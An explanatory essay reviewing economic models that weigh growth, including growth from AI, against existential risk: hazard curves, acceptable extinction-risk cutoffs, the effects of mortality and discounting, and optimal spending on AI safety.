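Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted the two-sector model to this kind of danger. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, is:

hazard = k · C^q · H^(−β)

C is society's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, and k is a constant. Totals matter because the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on the number of dangerous laboratories, not the number per person.

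If C and H grow in proportion, the hazard falls when β is greater than q and rises when q is greater than β. In the second case, a society that always spent the same share on safety would destroy itself. But people want to spend a larger share on safety as they get richer. When q is only moderately greater than β, Aschenbrenner finds that the hazard can first rise and then fall, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may therefore be in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to want to pay for safety. This result doesn't require special concern for distant generations, since the people in the model are selfish and impatient.

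A simpler version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, makes the mechanism easier to see. Technology A grows steadily and sets the most that society can consume. A planner chooses the fraction x to consume and gives up the rest for safety, so that C = Ax and:

hazard = k · A^a · x^b

At first people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, and the planner sets x at 1. The hazard then rises as technology advances. Later the planner begins to make sacrifices, up to the point where:

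C^(1−γ) = b · hazard · V

The left side is the gain in well-being from consuming proportionally more, and the right side is the loss from the higher hazard that comes with it, where V is the discounted value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, utility is bounded and V levels off, so the hazard has to fall as consumption grows. With γ = 2, the hazard halves in the long run each time consumption doubles. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself.

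With log utility the hazard also falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. Under the same preferences, growth stops in the two-period model but continues at full speed in the two-sector model, so what a society should do depends on where the danger comes from as well as on people's preferences.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5 and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. These figures depend on parameters they chose partly to make the curve easy to see. In the long run, their parameters imply that consumption grows at only 40% of the rate of technology, which is within the range Jones found. They also imply that the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve.

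### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing growth is usually the wrong response to extinction risk when the danger comes from having a technology rather than inventing it. Total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, and moving twice as fast halves that time. Stopping growth altogether keeps the hazard at its current level forever, and even a hazard of 0.1% a year gives only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. In their simulation, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

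Growth lowers risk in the model largely because people sooner become rich enough to accept strict limits on dangerous technology, so this result is not an argument against regulation.

The result also holds only if safety measures can keep up with technology. If a is at least as large as b, the hazard cannot fall unless people give up consumption they already have, and avoiding catastrophe would mean reducing consumption towards zero. The speed of growth then makes no difference to whether humanity survives. It also makes no difference when γ is 1 or less, since catastrophe is certain anyway, but faster growth can bring it sooner when γ is below 1.

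The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from the act of invention. In the roulette model, a given series of experiments carries the same total risk whether it takes ten years or a hundred, so only stopping reduces it. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one by one, going faster can increase the total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy makes this less likely, partly because they assume one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases fits this assumption, but protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not.

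In the abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk until it reaches that rate, beyond which growing faster again means giving up some safety.

These results assume that growth speeds up everything equally. If dangerous technologies arrive sooner but the means of controlling them do not, the world is exposed to the danger for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this uneven acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero.

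The assumption that a planner sets policy is even stronger. The planner may be impatient, but knows how dangerous each technology is, foresees how growth will change the value of the future, and can impose the right sacrifice on everyone. Real governments lack this foresight and often disagree about whether a risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of the best policy, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. They reply that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if this policy failure were severe and lasting.

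Rivalry between countries could cause such a failure. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. Each country may value its citizens' lives more every year and still refuse to disarm alone. The model has one planner for the whole world, so it cannot show whether growing wealth would make rivals more willing to agree on limits.

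## How much extinction risk would the model accept for growth from AI, and what would it pay to reduce it?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones considers an AI that might raise growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but might also kill everyone. He thinks the two possibilities are linked because an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

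### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the simpler of the paper's two models, a society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year raises consumption at rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. The society chooses T to maximize:

e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

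Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life is below the ratio of growth to risk:

v(c) < g/δ

Population size and the discount rate drop out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

In the November 2023 working paper, Jones sets annual growth with AI (g) at 10% and annual extinction risk (δ) at 1%. The AI should then run until v(c) rises from 6 to 10, the same stopping point as in the two-period model. With log utility, this takes 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises 57%, and the risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

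Even with log utility, the 40-year gamble is only modestly better than leaving the AI off. Survivors' utility rises from 6 to 10, but a one-third chance of death brings expected utility down to 6.7.

If δ is 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society never turns the AI on, even with log utility. Doubling the risk thus cuts the time the AI runs from 40 years to zero, and Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up". We therefore can't use the model to decide how long to run a real AI without a good estimate of the risk.

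The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is off. Houlden's online commentary, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, this reduces the AI's optimal running time from 37 years to 15 and the risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%. Ordinary growth matters less if AI growth is much faster than 10% a year.

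### A single decision to adopt AI

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth from the start. A social planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption brings a one-time probability of extinction, and the risk cutoff is the largest probability at which adoption still raises expected welfare:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI if humanity survives)

Welfare here is the discounted sum of everyone's utility. In the 2023 version, the planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so the total discount rate is 2%. With γ = 2, ū = 7 and today's consumption set at 1, welfare per person alive today is:

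7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The first term, 350, is what welfare would be if everyone always lived at the utility ceiling. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which is smaller when consumption grows faster. Without AI, g is 2% and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, g is 10% and welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. That removes the shortfall, but welfare rises only to 350, so the cutoff is 7.1%.

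Now suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. The total discount rate falls to 1.5%, and welfare with 10% growth becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458. The cutoff jumps to 29%. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
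| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this result unappealing and sees that as consistent with economists' usual preference for γ above 1.

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would add only one unit of utility to an average American's year, but an extra year of life adds at least six. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%, so almost all of the 29% comes from longer lives.

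Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units". Someone who might die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe cares about the total chance of dying, so a cure for cancer can directly offset some risk from AI.

But the assumed medical gain is enormous. The model gives people the same chance of dying at every age, so halving that chance doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them would add only about eight years. If people discount their own future by 1% a year, lengthening a life from 80 years to 88 justifies an extinction risk of only about 6%. A cutoff of 25% or more requires an AI that slows aging.

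Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes much larger gains. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without a great medical advance. In the simplest version, launching superintelligence raises existing people's life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%, which requires success to multiply their remaining years more than thirtyfold. Bostrom also tries versions in which extra years lose value and safety improves with time. High risks are still often worth accepting, though for many settings the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full use. The analysis counts only people who already exist, and Bostrom warns in an online version of the paper that it leaves out the aim of minimizing extinction risk for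 its own sake.

### Counting future generations

Caring more about the future makes Jones's planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. In the 2023 version with γ = 2, lowering the total discount rate from 2% to 0.55% reduces the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so AI would add little to their welfare, while extinction would take away all of it.

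If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. This result depends on the 2023 model's fixed birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. With mortality halved, the total discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes a steady stream of welfare eleven times as valuable. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year, so the population doesn't grow forever, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50%.

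In April 2024, Jones announced in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* a revision that adds up whole lifetimes and separates two kinds of discounting. People may discount their own later years even if the planner weights all generations equally. Houlden describes the result for a singularity that doubles life expectancy to 200 years. If people discount their own future by 1% a year and mortality stays at today's 1%, a lifetime at the utility ceiling is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of that utility. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or 66.7 years. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

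In July 2025 slides summarizing the published article, Jones also gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 25% if AI halves mortality, and says this holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Without longer lives, he gives 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3. The 91% figure is therefore not good evidence that concern for future generations justifies enormous risks.

Heavy discounting can produce equally strange results. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that early gains may outweigh extinction even if it is certain to come eventually. With the 2023 model's 2% total discount rate and γ = 2, infinite consumption now would outweigh certain extinction more than about 130 years away.

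### Is extinction only the sum of individual deaths?

As in the two-period model, a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones concedes that many people think extinction is worse and that this view could lower the cutoffs. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the paper ignores the real arguments against extinction and so massively overvalues risky options.

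The richer model counts the lost welfare of people not yet born, but it includes no separate value for the survival of humanity or its culture. If adding such a value made extinction twice as bad as the welfare loss the model already counts, each cutoff would halve. For 10% growth with γ = 2, it would fall from 4.9% to about 2.4%.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects, conversely, that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering whether it might have reasons to help them. This objection concerns the size of the risk and doesn't change the cutoff the planner compares it with.

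### Adopting later

If the risk is below the cutoff, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work can't reduce the risk any further, and only then apply the cutoff.

In the 2023 model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, adopting now at a 4% risk gives expected welfare of 328.0. Waiting a year and then adopting at the same risk lowers it only slightly, to 327.6. Waiting would therefore raise expected welfare if a year of safety work cut the risk from 4% to below about 3.9%.

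Houlden found less support for pauses in a version of the model where risk builds up while the AI runs. The planner would pause only if safety improved quickly and either utility was not very curved or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had caused the analysis to miss the best solution, and that pauses are worthwhile in more cases once the error is corrected. All these calculations assume that the pause is used to make AI safer. A pause without safety research would delay the benefits and might not reduce the risk.

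### How high is the ceiling?

The cutoffs depend on utility at levels of consumption that nobody has experienced. Today's value of a statistical life (VSL) fixes v(c) at present incomes, but not at 55 times present consumption. If consumption doubled, utility would be 6.7 with the log function and 6.5 with γ = 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in data. At 55 times today's consumption, the figures are 10 and just under 7.

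Trammell's argument about new products is especially relevant here because an AI that transformed the economy would presumably invent things that no amount of money can buy today, which could raise the ceiling on utility. If the ceiling rose from 7 to 8, the 2023 cutoff for infinite consumption would increase from 7.1% to about 19%. The planner's caution depends heavily on the mathematical form of the utility function, and no existing estimate of the VSL can confirm that form so far beyond present incomes.

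### Who gains and who decides

The planner also treats everyone as having the same consumption. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain and may be more willing to gamble. With γ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and someone with twice the average values it at 13. If AI brought 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, only the poorer person would want to run it.

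These results assume that people share in the growth. Those whose incomes and lifespans did not improve would have no reason to accept any risk. Jones (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute, but wonders whether the transition would be hard. The models include no process for sharing the gains.

They also leave out competition between developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though success has a negative expected value. A planner's cutoff is therefore a poor guide to how much risk such firms will take.

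### What to pay for safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If AI poses at least as large a risk, similar spending might be reasonable.

The comparison has limits. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks 4% was necessarily the right amount. It was also clear how staying at home prevented infection, while the effect of spending on AI safety is much harder to estimate.

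The formula for the best share of income to spend, s, resembles the one for health:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in extinction risk from spending 1% more on safety. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01 and the risk is about 1%. Multiplying these by the value of remaining life, 180 years of consumption, gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Of the three inputs, only the value of life has much evidence behind it. The July 2025 slides have the same 1.8%, but with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk.

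In the full model, the risk arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

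These results exclude future generations. When Jones includes as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the value of an average American's remaining life, the baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's value of life. Ten years of such spending would cost about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person, but reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at a value of a statistical life of $10 million. The model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost.

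Counting the cost of all ten years of spending changes the baseline answer to zero, since even the first dollar yields only about 42 cents of benefit. It also reduces the 1.8% from the simple formula to 0.18% a year. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is not an extreme assumption, since the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Counting future generations as Jones does would also justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year at the original 1% risk.

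Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without giving any weight to future generations. Basic arithmetic supports this if the spending works. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.3 trillion to 330 million Americans.

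In October 2025, Jones suggested a much smaller budget than the model's, saying that a third of 1% of American GDP, about $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify. Ten years of this spending would cost $1 trillion and would need to reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under the baseline assumptions it would achieve only about a third of that reduction, but with a starting risk of 5% the benefits would comfortably exceed the cost. Jones also points out that AI companies do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety.
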